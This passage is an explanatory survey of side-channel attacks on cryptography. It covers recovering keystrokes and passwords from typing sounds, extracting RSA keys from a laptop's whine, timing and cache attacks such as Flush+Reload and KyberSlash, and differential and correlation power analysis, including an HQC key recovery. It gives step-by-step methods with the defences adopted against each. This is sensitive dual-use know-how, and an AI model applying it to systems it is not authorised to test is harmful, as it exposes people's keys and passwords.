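Language models help little with random passwords, which lack predictable patterns. Maurya and colleagues found that language models increased the share of passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points when the passwords resembled ones people choose, but by at most 2 or 3 points when they were random. Okada and colleagues didn't try to recover random passwords, and their main method covers only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops.

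An attacker can recover even a random password from the sound of typing. She can learn how each key sounds from a recording of someone typing English, and then recognise the keys in any order. Zhuang and colleagues trained a program on the sound of ordinary English being typed, then tested it on random passwords made of letters. It found 90% of the five-letter passwords within 20 guesses, although nearly 12 million such passwords are possible.

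A rough calculation gives similar cause for concern about unfamiliar keyboards. If DECKER's errors were independent, its 81.3% accuracy per key would let it get all eight characters of a random password right on the first try about 19% of the time. Maurya also found that the right key was among its five best guesses 95.7% of the time. Under the same assumption, all eight characters would be on their respective lists about 70% of the time, leaving at most 5⁸, or about 390,000, passwords to try out of the roughly 218 trillion that eight letters and digits can form. A website that blocks repeated guesses would stop most such searches, but an attacker who had stolen a file of scrambled passwords could test every candidate on her own computer.

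Touch typing also makes keys harder to recognize by sound. In *A Closer Look at Keyboard Acoustic Emanations*, Halevi and Saxena (2012) found that recognition fell from 64% when people searched for each key to 40% when they touch-typed. Touch typists strike keys with different fingers, at different angles and in quicker succession, so the sound of each key is less consistent.

Distance alone was less of an obstacle for Okada and colleagues. They used a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations in a solid surface instead of sound in the air, so the NSA's sheet of paper would make little difference. From three metres away on the same desk, the attack scored about 0.9 or better on all four laptops after 200 keystrokes. It needed 150 to 250 keystrokes through a wall, and generally 200 to 250 over Google Meet, Teams and Zoom with noise suppression switched off. Strong suppression can remove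 much of the typing sound, so these call settings favoured the attacker.

All of those tests took place in fairly quiet rooms, at about 35 decibels. Okada and colleagues then played noise through a loudspeaker while someone typed on the MacBook. The scores after 300 keystrokes were as follows:

| Noise at the laptop | Desk, 3 m | Through a wall | Google Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB, steady hiss | 0.993 | 0.973 | 0.980 |
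| 40 dB, voices | 0.993 | 0.263 | 0.993 |
| 50 dB, steady hiss | 0.993 | 0.277 | 0.990 |
| 50 dB, voices | 0.963 | 0.182 | 0.980 |
| 60 dB, steady hiss | 0.970 | 0.257 | 0.983 |
| 60 dB, voices | 0.383 | 0.240 | 0.970 |

A score of about 0.25 is close to useless, since even unrelated English texts have some letters in matching places. The attack through the wall therefore worked only in near-silence. The attack across the desk also failed when there were voices at 60 decibels, about the level of ordinary conversation. Voices are harder to separate from keystrokes than a steady hiss is, because both voices and keystrokes vary from moment to moment. Noise affected the attack over Google Meet least, probably because the laptop's own microphone is so close to the keys.

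### An RSA key from a laptop's whine

Computers make noise even when nobody is typing. Coils and capacitors in a laptop's power supply circuits vibrate slightly as the current through them changes, and some give off a faint, high-pitched whine. The current depends on what the processor is doing, so the whine does too. In 2004 Shamir and Tromer showed that different RSA keys produced different sounds, though telling two keys apart is much easier than recovering one.

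A common microphone samples sound too slowly to pick out a single step of a processor's calculation. It takes 44,100 samples a second, so a processor running at two gigahertz goes through about 45,000 cycles between one sample and the next. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer nevertheless extracted complete 4096-bit RSA keys from several models of laptop (*RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, 2013). They chose messages that made one bit of the key affect the sound for many milliseconds.

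The attack targeted GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. A 4096-bit RSA key is built from two secret primes of about 2,048 bits each, and anyone who learns one of them can work out the rest of the key. To save time, GnuPG did its calculations with each prime separately. For the prime *q*, it began by dividing the incoming number by *q* and keeping the remainder.

The attacker finds *q* one bit at a time from the left. She sends a number that consists of the bits she already knows, then a 0, then all ones. If the next bit of *q* is 1, her number is smaller than *q*, and the division leaves it unchanged. If the next bit is 0, her number is at least as large as *q*, and the division turns it into something else. Here is how it works for a tiny prime, 181, which is 10110101 in binary:

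| Bits already known | Number sent | Remainder | Next bit of *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10011111 | 10011111 | 1 |
| 101 | 10101111 | 10101111 | 1 |
| 1011 | 10110111 | 00000010 | 0 |

The attacker can hear the remainder's effect, though she can't see the remainder itself. GnuPG used it in a form of square-and-multiply, so the same remainder went into a thousand or more multiplications in a row. A remainder with a long run of ones produced many zeros inside GnuPG's multiplication routine, which had shortcuts for zeros, while an irregular remainder produced few. The processor therefore worked in a different pattern in each case. Because the pattern repeated throughout the decryption, it changed the frequencies in the whine, and the attacker only had to tell two sustained sounds apart.

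After each answer, the attacker adds the new bit to the ones she knows and sends the next number. She needs to find only about 1,000 bits by listening, because a known mathematical method recovers the rest of a prime from its first half. The attack took up to an hour, or about three and a half seconds per bit. A mobile phone next to the laptop could record the sound well enough, and a more sensitive microphone worked from four metres away.

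The laptop also had to decrypt the attacker's messages, one after another. Genkin and colleagues pointed to an email add-on that decrypted incoming messages automatically, so an attacker could trigger the decryption by sending the victim encrypted emails.

GnuPG's developers released a fix when the researchers published the attack in December 2013. The program now picks a fresh random number *r* for each message and multiplies the incoming number *y* by *rᵉ*, where *e* is the public exponent that people use to encrypt messages to the key's owner. Decrypting *y* × *rᵉ* gives the original message multiplied by *r*, so the program divides by *r* to recover the message. The attacker no longer controls the number that goes into the multiplications, so her long runs of ones disappear. Even with the fix, Genkin and colleagues could still tell different RSA keys apart by their sound.

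## How does running time reveal a secret key?

A timing attack needs only a clock and a way to tell when a calculation starts and ends. On average, the total running time reveals only how many of the key's bits are ones, but Kocher recovered the order of the bits by comparing how long the same key took on many different messages.

### Guessing one bit at a time

Kocher's attacker knows which messages the device processed, how long each one took, and how the device does its arithmetic. She doesn't know the secret exponent, which has to stay the same from one message to the next.

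Suppose she has already worked out the first ten bits. For each message, she can run the first ten steps on her own computer and arrive at the same intermediate result as the device. Whether the device then multiplied by the message or went straight on to squaring depends on the eleventh bit. She now does the following:

1. She guesses that the bit is 1 and works out how long the first eleven steps would have taken for each message.
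2. She subtracts that time from the measured total.
3. She calculates the variance of what is left, which measures how widely the values spread around their average.
4. She does the same for a guess of 0 and keeps whichever guess gives the smaller variance.

She then moves on to the twelfth bit and reuses the same measurements.

Subtracting the time predicted by a right guess removes a real source of variation from the totals. A wrong guess adds variation because the subtracted time is for a calculation that the device never did, so it is unrelated to the measured total.

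If an exponent has 64 bits and the times of the 64 steps are independent, each with variance *v*, the total time has variance 64*v*. Subtracting the times of the ten known steps leaves 54*v*. The attacker then guesses the eleventh bit and subtracts the time that step would take. If the guess is right, 53*v* remains. If it is wrong, the device's real eleventh step is still in the total, and subtracting the time of an unrelated step raises the variance to 55*v*, because variances of independent quantities add even when one quantity is subtracted from another. Measurement noise adds the same amount in both cases.

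Kocher gives general formulas for the variance left after an attacker guesses the first *b* bits of a *w*-bit exponent, with the first error after *c* correct bits. In this example, *w* = 64, *b* = 11 and *c* = 10. A fully correct guess leaves (*w* − *b*)*v* = 53*v*. For a wrong guess, his paper gives (*w* − *b* + 2*c*)*v*, which would be 73*v*. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the variance would then grow with every bit the attacker got right. His next calculation replaces the factor with (*w* − *b*) + 2(*b* − *c*), which gives 55*v*.

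A gap between 53 and 55 is small, and with only a few messages the wrong guess can easily come out ahead by luck. More messages help because the expected gap between the two sums of squares grows in proportion to the number of messages *j*, while the random fluctuations in it grow only with √*j*. Kocher puts the chance that the right guess has the smaller variance at about

Φ(√(*j*(*b* − *c*) / 2(*w* − *b*))),

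where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. In the toy case the expression under the root is *j*/106, so with negligible measurement noise the chances are as follows:

| Messages | Chance of choosing the right bit |
|---|---|
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 500 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The attacker can also recover from a mistake. If she gets the eleventh bit wrong, all her later intermediate results are wrong too, so each further step adds variance instead of removing it. By the fifteenth bit, the remaining variance is 59*v*, compared with 49*v* if she had guessed every bit correctly. She can keep a list of the most likely candidates and switch to another if the variance for her current one starts rising.

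Kocher checked this on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120-megahertz Pentium. A single modular multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12. He predicted that 250 timings would favour a correct first step over an incorrect one 84% of the time. In his test, the correct step won 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5%. (He describes 20 groups of timings at 127 positions, which makes 2,540 comparisons, so the true figure may be 85%.)

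Adding random delays to a device only forces the attacker to collect more timings, and the number needed grows roughly as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker needs 1,000 timings to break a device whose running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Random delays with a standard deviation of one second would raise that number to about ten million and slow every operation by several seconds.

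### Timing a web server

For several years researchers applied timing attacks only to devices such as smart cards. According to *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003), people generally thought web servers were safe. A server runs many programs at once, which ought to hide small timing differences. Common RSA software also calculated separately with each of the two secret primes. An attacker who doesn't know the primes can't repeat the first steps on her own computer, so Kocher's main attack fails.

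Brumley and Boneh attacked OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many web servers used. To open a secure connection, a browser sent the server a random value encrypted with the server's public key, and the server decrypted it. Their attacker instead sent a number she chose. The server decrypted it, detected that the format was wrong and returned an error, and she only needed to know how long the reply took.

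She finds the smaller prime, *q*, one bit at a time from the left, as in the acoustic attack on GnuPG. For each bit, she compares the decryption times of two numbers that begin with the bits she knows. The first number continues with all zeros, and the second with a 1 followed by zeros. If the next bit of *q* is 1, neither number is larger than *q* and they take similar times. If it is 0, the second number is larger than *q* and the times differ. For example, suppose *q* is 181 (10110101 in binary) and she knows the first three bits, 101. She compares 160 with 176. Both are below 181, so the next bit is 1. She then compares 176 with 184, which lie on either side of 181, so the bit after that is 0.

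The times differ because, as in GnuPG, the first division leaves a number just below *q* unchanged but reduces one just above it to a small remainder. This had two effects on OpenSSL's speed, in opposite directions:

- OpenSSL sometimes had to subtract *q* once more at the end of a multiplication, and it had to do so more often when the remainder was large. This slowed down numbers just below *q*.
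- OpenSSL had a fast method for multiplying numbers of equal length and a slower one for unequal lengths. A small remainder usually needed the slower one, which slowed down numbers just above *q*.

The first effect was larger for about the first 32 bits, and the second for most of the rest. The attacker therefore looks at the size of the difference and ignores its direction.

One comparison isn't enough, because OpenSSL handled about five bits of the exponent at a time and rarely multiplied by the attacker's number itself. For each of the two numbers being compared, Brumley and Boneh instead timed 400 neighbouring numbers, seven times each, which makes 2 × 400 × 7 = 5,600 queries per bit. For a 1,024-bit key, the attacker has to find only the first half of *q*, which is 256 bits, so the attack took 1,433,600 queries and about two hours. Against a copy of OpenSSL compiled without optimisation,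 it needed fewer than 359,000 queries.

The attack worked on a web server half a mile away, with three routers in between, because averaging repeated timings reduced the network's noise. It also worked between two *virtual machines*, simulated computers that share a physical machine but are supposed to be isolated. Schindler and Koç later helped make the attack more than ten times as efficient by using an earlier phase of the calculation, in which more of the multiplications depend on the attacker's number.

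These results undercut both reasons for thinking servers were safe. Kocher had proposed a defence in 1996 called *blinding*, the same random multiplication that GnuPG later used to stop the acoustic attack. Blinding slows decryption by only 2% to 10%, and OpenSSL offered it as an option, but common web server software didn't turn it on. Soon after Brumley and Boneh's work, OpenSSL and several other libraries turned it on by default, and the attack failed against the new version.

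A program that passes a test for timing leaks may fail it after an unrelated update. When Brumley and Boneh added six do-nothing instructions to a test program, the time difference for one bit of the key reversed direction. The extra instructions had moved the rest of the code slightly in memory, which changed how it used the cache, among other things.

### How the cache leaks

A processor is much faster than the computer's main memory, so it keeps copies of recently used data in a cache to avoid spending much of its time waiting. The cache stores data in blocks called *lines*, typically of 64 bytes. Most processors have several levels of cache. On the Intel Core i5-3470, each of the four cores (units that can each run a program) has its own small caches, and all four share a larger six-megabyte cache.

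Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014), timed 100,000 reads from the nearest cache and 100,000 from main memory on this processor. The cache reads took 44 clock cycles, including measurement overhead, while over 98% of the main memory reads took between 270 and 290. Anyone who can time a read can therefore tell whether the data was in the cache, and so whether some program has used it recently.

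Running time can reveal the key used by AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. To save time, many programs looked up parts of the AES calculation in precomputed tables. In the first round, these programs XORed each byte of the message with a byte of the key and used the result as a position in a table. The key therefore affected which lines of the table the program read, and the running time depended on whether those lines were in the cache.

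In 2005, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein used encryption times to recover an AES key from a server. In his attack, the attacker sets up a copy of the server with a key she knows, sends it many random messages, and records how long each encryption takes. For each of the 16 byte positions, she works out which table positions go with slow encryptions. She then sends random messages to the real server and finds which message bytes go with slow encryptions there.

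The two patterns differ only by an XOR with the unknown key byte. Suppose the copy is slowest when the table position is 00000110, and the real server is slowest when the message byte is 01010011. The key byte is probably the XOR of these two values, 01010101. In practice she compares all 256 averages, because a single slowest value could be a fluke. Cryptographers call this a *profiled attack*, because the attacker first measures a similar device whose secrets she knows.

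In *AES cache timing attack*, Bernstein (2005) used encryption timings to recover 105 of the key's 128 bits. He then tried the remaining 2²³ possibilities, about eight million keys, against one message whose encrypted form he knew. His test server made the attack easier by reporting its own clock readings with each reply, so he didn't have to separate the encryption time from network delays.

An attacker who can run a program on the victim's computer can do much better. In *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005) had a spy program fill the cache with its own data, let the cipher run, and then time how long it took to read that data again. Slow reads showed where the cipher had pushed the spy's data out of the cache. Against Linux's disk encryption, they recovered a full AES key from 800 disk writes made in 65 milliseconds.

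### Flush+Reload

An attacker who fills the cache learns only which part of it the victim used, and many memory lines share each part. Yarom and Falkner found a way to monitor a single memory line of a program's code.

The attack relies on shared memory. When two programs on a computer use the same file, such as a library, the operating system usually loads it into memory once and lets both read it. Some systems for running virtual machines also search for identical pieces of memory and merge them. Neither program can change the shared copy, but both share its place in the cache. Intel processors had an instruction that let any program remove a line from all levels of the cache, even without permission to change the data.

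The spy program repeats three steps:

1. *Flush.* It removes a chosen line of the victim's code from the cache.
2. *Wait.* It gives the victim time to run.
3. *Reload.* It reads the line and times the read. Under 120 cycles means that the victim has used the line in the meantime, and a longer time means that it hasn't.

Yarom and Falkner used this on GnuPG, which was still using square-and-multiply. They watched one line each from the code for squaring, multiplying and taking the remainder, and repeated the measurement every 2,500 clock cycles. For each bit of the exponent, GnuPG squared and then multiplied only if the bit was 1, so the order of operations revealed the exponent, as in the power trace imagined earlier, but without any measuring equipment.

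Kocher's attacker needs hundreds of messages because she sees only the total time of each operation. The Flush+Reload spy program records the order of the steps, and it recovered nearly all the bits of a 2,048-bit key from one signature lasting about 18 milliseconds. On the noisier of two test computers, it recovered an average of 98.7% of the bits when it shared an operating system with the signing program, and 96.7% when the two ran in separate virtual machines. On the other computer, with a shared operating system, it missed an average of only 1.4 bits out of about 2,045.

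The missing bits cause more trouble than these percentages suggest, because the attacker can't always tell where they belong. A gap of ten time slots could hide one 1 or two 0s, and a wrong guess shifts every bit after it. But the errors fall in different places in each recording. When Yarom and Falkner combined random pairs of recordings by hand, at most one wrong bit remained, so two signatures are enough to recover the key.

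The tests ran on otherwise idle computers, with the spy program and GnuPG on the same physical processor. Other programs would add noise, and the spy program couldn't distinguish between several copies of GnuPG running at once. The attack didn't work on the newer AMD processors tested, probably because data could stay in one core's own cache after the spy program had removed it from the shared cache.

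Yarom and Falkner's recordings also contained some squarings that appeared too early. The processor had predicted that the next bit would be 0 and started loading the code for the next squaring before checking the bit. The later Spectre attacks exploited this behavior, but Yarom and Falkner treated it only as a source of false readings, which they reduced by monitoring memory lines further into each function.

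GnuPG's developers responded with a version that multiplies at every bit and discards the result if the bit is 0. Yarom and Falkner thought this would stop Flush+Reload but probably not other cache attacks, since the program still read different data depending on the key. They also warned that a compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions, can remove a multiplication whose result is never used, but they judged that it would keep this one.

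### A division in post-quantum software

The stricter approach is *constant-time code*, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secrets. Its running time can still vary on processors that change speed with their power use, as the Hertzbleed attack showed. Developers wrote the official software for Kyber in this style. Kyber, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has standardised as ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to resist the quantum computers that could one day break RSA.

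In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) found that this code could still leak the key through its running time. Several lines divide a number that depends on the secret key by 3,329, a fixed prime, and processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. The programmers could reasonably expect this not to matter, since compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication. Anyone who compiled the code with ordinary settings and inspected the result would have found no division.

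But the popular compiler gcc has a setting that makes programs as small as possible, which developers often use for small devices. With that setting, gcc generally left the division in. For 32-bit MIPS processors, it did so even when optimising for speed. As a result, only some of the programs compiled from the same source code leaked.

The attack on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap small computer, shows how little variation is enough. In the version of Kyber that the researchers attacked, the secret key consists of 512 whole numbers between −3 and 3. During decryption the program calculates 256 values *t* and divides 2*t* + 1,664 by 3,329 for each one. On this computer, the division takes at least 20 cycles longer once *t* reaches 833. The attacker prepares a ciphertext for which one of these values is

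*t* = 208 − 72*s*,

where *s* is one of the secret numbers. If *s* is 3, then *t* is −8, which becomes 3,321 because Kyber calculates modulo 3,329, and the division is slow. For any other *s*, *t* lies between 64 and 424 and the division is fast. Replacing 72 with 107 makes the division slow for both 2 and 3, and other multipliers test for the remaining values. The other 255 divisions take about the same time whatever the secret is.

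Other delays in a decryption can easily hide a difference of 20 cycles, so the attacker repeats each test many times. In all ten runs, Bernstein and colleagues recovered the whole key within two to four hours, using at most 1.8 million decryptions. Their program ran on the same processor as the victim.

A second leak was much faster to exploit. After decrypting a message, Kyber encrypts the result again and compares it with the ciphertext it received. This check is meant to guard against specially prepared ciphertexts, but it also contains divisions, and their running time reveals which of two messages the decryption produced. On the Cortex-M4, a small chip for embedded devices, an attack using 6,144 ciphertexts recovered the key of a stronger version of Kyber in about four minutes, again in ten out of ten attempts. Sending the ciphertexts took most of that time. The chip timed itself in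 this test, but the attack also worked when a separate device did the timing, so some systems may be vulnerable to it remotely.

The maintainers of various libraries patched them soon after the researchers reported the problem. The official Kyber code now multiplies by a fixed number instead of dividing, so it no longer relies on the compiler to replace the division.

In 1996, Kocher had listed division instructions and compiler optimisations among the causes of timing differences, so the developers of Kyber had missed a known danger. To find similar cases, Bernstein and colleagues modified Valgrind, a tool that monitors programs as they run, to report any instruction that handles secret data and can vary in duration. They ran it on more than 1,000 implementations of ciphers and related methods and found several other potential leaks. Because Valgrind examines the compiled program, it can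 catch a division that looks harmless in the source code, but a clean result applies only to the compiler and settings that produced that program.

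## How does power consumption reveal a key, and how many measurements are needed?

Removing the division from Kyber stops its running time from depending on secret values, but the processor may still draw more current for some values than for others. An attacker who can measure that current can therefore attack code that passes every timing test.

### Why the current depends on the data

A chip represents each bit as a high or a low voltage. To change a bit, it has to charge or discharge some wiring, which takes current, while a bit that stays the same takes very little. Sanjaya and colleagues give the power that this switching uses as

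P = α × C × V² × f,

where *C* is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it holds per volt), *V* is the supply voltage, *f* is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle. The data affects α. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, point out that adding 167 and 185 may switch more transistors than adding 1 and 0.

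To measure the current, the attacker puts a small resistor (for example, 50 ohms) in the device's power line and records the voltage across it. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun introduced the main statistical attack on power use in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), and noted that suitable recording equipment already cost less than $400.

A Georgia Tech lecture describes an experiment that measured power consumption 200 times for each of the 256 possible values of a byte (eight bits). The 51,200 readings form nine overlapping groups, one for each possible number of ones in the byte (its Hamming weight), from zero to eight. Values with the same number of ones use about the same power, wherever the ones appear.

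A chip uses power to change bits, not to hold them, so Hamming weight isn't always the right measure. In *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, Brier, Clavier and Olivier (2004) instead count the bits that differ between a new value and whatever was on the same wires before or after it. On one chip, they ran a three-instruction program with all 256 values of a byte. The power followed the number of bits that differed between the byte and its memory address at one moment, and between the byte and the code of the next instruction at another. Some chips reset their wires to zero between values, which makes the number of changed bits equal to the Hamming weight.

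### Reading a key from one trace

*Simple power analysis* means reading a trace directly. On an RSA device that Kocher and colleagues tested, multiplications used more power than squarings and showed up as taller bumps. A single trace therefore revealed the order of operations in square-and-multiply, which gave the secret exponent.

Less obvious features of a power trace can also reveal a key. Another RSA device produced an extra bump only when the decrypted message was larger than one of the two secret primes. An attacker can find that prime bit by bit by choosing messages and checking for the bump, as in the attacks on GnuPG and OpenSSL.

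Simple power analysis works only when the differences in power consumption are large enough to see. In most dedicated encryption circuits they aren't, and a single bit of data usually has a much smaller effect than the noise. In one 1999 test, Kocher and colleagues measured the effect of one bit as about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the normal variation in current at that moment.

### Averaging many traces

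*Differential power analysis* recovers these small effects by averaging. AES is a convenient example. It handles a message in blocks of 16 bytes and, with a 128-bit key, begins by XORing each byte of the block with the matching byte of the key. It then replaces each result with an entry from a fixed table of 256 bytes, the *S-box*. If *p* is a byte of the message, *k* is a byte of the key and *S* is the table, the output is

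S(p XOR k).

The table is public, and the attacker is assumed to know the message, so *k* is the only unknown.

In 2011, Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card's power consumption as it encrypted 4,000 random messages with the same key. At the moment the card computed the first S-box output, the power reading averaged 116.9 units when the output's last bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings varied by about 10 units either way, so a single reading was weak evidence of the bit's value.

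The attack goes as follows:

1. Guess the key byte *k*.
2. For each trace, use the guess and the known message to calculate the last bit of the S-box output.
3. Put the traces with a 1 in one pile and those with a 0 in another.
4. Average each pile and subtract one average from the other at every moment of the recording.
5. Repeat for all 256 guesses and choose the one that gives the largest difference.

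If the guess is right, the piles differ in a bit that the card handled, so their averages differ by about five units at that moment. A wrong guess sorts the traces roughly at random, and the difference approaches zero as the number of traces grows. With 2,000 traces in each pile, chance alone would produce a difference of only about 0.3 units, so five units stands out. With 50 in each pile, chance would produce about two units, and one of the many wrong guesses could easily show a larger difference than the right one. In the test, the correct value, 103, was obvious from its spikes.

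The attacker doesn't need to know when the device looks up the table, because she compares the averages at every moment. If she has the ciphertext, she doesn't need the message either, because she can use the same method to work backwards from the last round of the cipher.

The original 1999 attack was on DES, which has eight S-boxes, each fed by six bits of the key. Kocher and colleagues could identify the right six bits using 1,000 traces. With 64 guesses for each S-box, the attack finds 48 of the 56 key bits, and trying the other eight takes at most 256 attempts. Kocher and colleagues reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products.

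### Sixteen small searches

A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try. But each S-box output in the first round depends on only one byte of the key, so the attacker can test the 16 bytes separately, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

Cryptographers call this *divide and conquer*, and the burglar beat the PIN lock the same way. The attacker can reuse the same traces for all 16 bytes by sorting them differently for each one. She has to target the start or end of the encryption, because AES mixes the bytes together in between, and each value soon depends on too many key bits to guess.

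Kocher and colleagues also attacked AES on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. Each encryption leaked less information than an encryption on the smart card, but the FPGA was much faster. They captured 65,536 encryptions in a single recording and recovered the whole key 125 seconds after starting. Recording the same encryptions one by one would have taken over an hour.

### Using all eight bits

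Sorting by one bit treats the other seven bits of the S-box output as noise, although they also affect the power. *Correlation power analysis* uses all eight. The attacker assumes that the measured power is

L = a × HW(S(p XOR k)) + b + noise,

where HW is the Hamming weight, *a* is the extra power for each 1, and *b* is the power the device uses anyway. This is a *leakage model*, an assumption about how the measurement depends on the data. She doesn't have to know *a* or *b*. For each guess of *k*, she predicts the Hamming weights and checks how well they match the measurements.

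In a made-up example with *a* = 2, *b* = 50 and a little noise, the true key byte is 1, and the attacker is comparing it with 2. For the first message byte, 8, a key of 1 gives 8 XOR 1 = 9. The table entry for 9 is 00000001, which has one 1. A key of 2 gives 8 XOR 2 = 10, and the entry for 10 is 01100111, which has five 1s.

| Message byte | Ones if the key is 1 | Ones if the key is 2 | Measured power |
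|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 53 |
| 13 | 7 | 5 | 63 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 56 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 62 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 57 |

The power rises and falls with the predictions for key 1 but not with those for key 2. The attacker measures this with the *correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0.98 for key 1 and 0.08 for key 2. A real attack compares all 256 candidates and usually has far more noise, so five messages would not be enough.

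The S-box, which designers included to resist mathematical attacks, makes this attack easier. If the attacker could measure only *p* XOR *k*, a guess with one wrong bit would still predict the other seven correctly. Brier and colleagues calculated that such a guess keeps three quarters of the right guess's correlation, so the two are hard to tell apart. The S-box scrambles its input so thoroughly that even a nearly correct key usually gives very different predictions from the right one.

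An attacker who predicts only a single bit can still confuse two keys, because both may give the same value for that bit most of the time. For one S-box in DES, Brier and colleagues found two keys that give the same leftmost output bit for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. If one of these keys is correct, the other also produces a sizeable spike, which the researchers call a *ghost peak*. In practice, ghost peaks were sometimes larger than the correct key's peak. Comparing the whole output gives the attacker a better chance of telling the keys apart.

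### How many traces are enough?

The number of traces depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the attacker's predictions and the measured power when her guess is right. In the model of Brier and colleagues, ρ falls as the noise grows relative to the variation caused by the data. It is about 0.1 when the noise is ten times as large as that variation, and about 0.01 when the noise is 100 times as large.

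Mangard, Oswald and Popp (2007), in their textbook *Power Analysis Attacks*, give a standard estimate of the number of traces *N*:

N ≈ 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)))².

The attacker wants the right key to show a higher correlation than a wrong one whose true correlation is zero. Both correlations fluctuate by chance, and *z* sets how certain she wants to be that they come out in the right order. A value of 3.719 corresponds to 99.99%, and gives the following numbers:

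| Correlation ρ | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 95 |
| 0.2 | about 680 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 |
| 0.01 | about 277,000 |

For small correlations, the formula gives about 28/ρ² traces. A tenfold drop in correlation therefore requires a hundred times as many traces, the same squared relationship as for noise in Kocher's timing attack. If all eight bits affect the power equally, an attacker who predicts only one of them gets about 35% of the full correlation, so she needs roughly eight times as many traces as if she predicted all eight.

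The estimate fits the published attacks reasonably well. In *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018), 20 traces were too few to identify the key byte, and in one case the correct value didn't rank first, but with about 100 traces it was clear. For the smart card that Kocher and colleagues attacked in 2011, the difference of five units corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, which gives an estimate of roughly 490 traces. They used 4,000 and said this was a lot for the amount of noise.

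The 99.99% applies to a single wrong key, and each byte has 255 wrong keys. The chance that at least one beats the right key could therefore be as high as 2.5% per byte, and searching thousands of moments in each trace adds more chances for error. An attacker can tolerate these errors because, if the resulting key doesn't decrypt a known message, she can try the second-best candidate for the bytes she is least sure of.

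The formula describes one particular method, but mutual information gives a minimum that applies to any method. If each trace reveals at most *I* bits about a key with *H(K)* bits of uncertainty, the attacker needs at least

N ≥ H(K) / I

traces to determine the key from the measurements alone. For an 8-bit key byte that leaks 0.01 bit per trace, that is 8/0.01 = 800 traces. Cleverer statistics can't reduce this number, although the attacker can stop earlier and search through the remaining candidates, as Bernstein did for the last 23 bits of his AES key.

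Without noise, the Hamming weight of an S-box output would reveal about 2.54 bits per trace, and an attack would need at least four traces. Noise that reduces the leak to 0.01 bit per trace hides more than 99% of that information, but an attack can still succeed within minutes.

With Gaussian noise and ρ = 0.1, a trace reveals at most about 0.007 bits, so the minimum is around 1,100 traces. The formula, which requires near-certainty, gives 2,750. Ordinary correlation analysis with the right leakage model is therefore within a factor of about 2.5 of the limit. The attacker gains more from a cleaner measurement than from better analysis, because each trace then reveals more, which lowers the minimum. She can get a cleaner measurement by, for example, placing her probe closer to the part of the chip that does the encryption.

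### A post-quantum key full of zeros

Power analysis also works on ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. One of these, HQC, does the same job as Kyber, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has selected it as a second standard. *Exploiting Load/Store Leakage of Sparse Vectors for Key Recovery in HQC* (Banegas, Smith and Zahreddine, July 2026) presents an attack on HQC that relies on an unusual feature of its secret key.

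The smallest version of HQC has a secret *y* of 17,669 bits, of which only 66 are ones. A small processor handles it in 553 pieces of 32 bits each. The ones can fall in at most 66 of these pieces, so at least 487 contain only zeros. Loading an all-zero piece takes slightly less power than loading any other. The code loads every piece in a fixed order, so its running time doesn't reveal which pieces are all zeros.

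Banegas and colleagues ran HQC's multiplication routine on an STM32F446RE, a small computer board with a Cortex-M4 processor. They measured it with a magnetic probe instead of a resistor, which works because changes in current also change the magnetic field around the chip. They compared each step with recordings of the same board processing only zeros, which makes this a profiled attack.

The attack needed about 500 traces for half of the pieces and about 5,000 for the other half. The source code handles 64 bits at a time, and the compiler split each 64-bit number into two. There were too few places inside the processor to keep all the numbers, so the compiled code wrote the lower half of each one back to memory, which leaked more than loading the numbers did. When the compiler optimised for speed instead of size, the code wrote both halves back, which would probably have made the attack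 easier.

The traces show which pieces are empty, but not where the ones are in the rest. In the smallest version, about 2,000 of the 17,669 bits are still unknown. To find them, the attacker uses the public key, which contains two numbers, *h* and *s*, related by

s = x + h × y,

where *x* is another secret with 66 ones. This amounts to 17,669 equations, one for each bit. The attacker picks about 2,000 of them at random, supposes that *x* is zero in all of them, and solves for *y*. If the result has the right number of ones, she has the key, and otherwise she picks again. She needs about 9,400 attempts on average, which Banegas and colleagues put at about 40 seconds on a computer with 48 cores. If she could only tell whether a full 64-bit number was zero, more bits would remain unknown and the same search would take over a week.

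Wrongly marking a piece as empty is worse than wrongly marking it as containing a one. The first mistake makes the attacker discard part of the key and never find it, while the second only gives her a few more unknowns to solve for. Banegas and colleagues therefore treated doubtful pieces as not empty.

The experiment was easier than an attack on a finished product. The researchers ran the multiplication by itself, on secrets they had recorded from another computer, and added signals to the program to mark when to start and stop measuring. A real attacker would have to find the right moment in a longer trace. She would also have to observe thousands of decryptions with the same key, and her traces would be useless if the device split *y* into fresh random parts each time.

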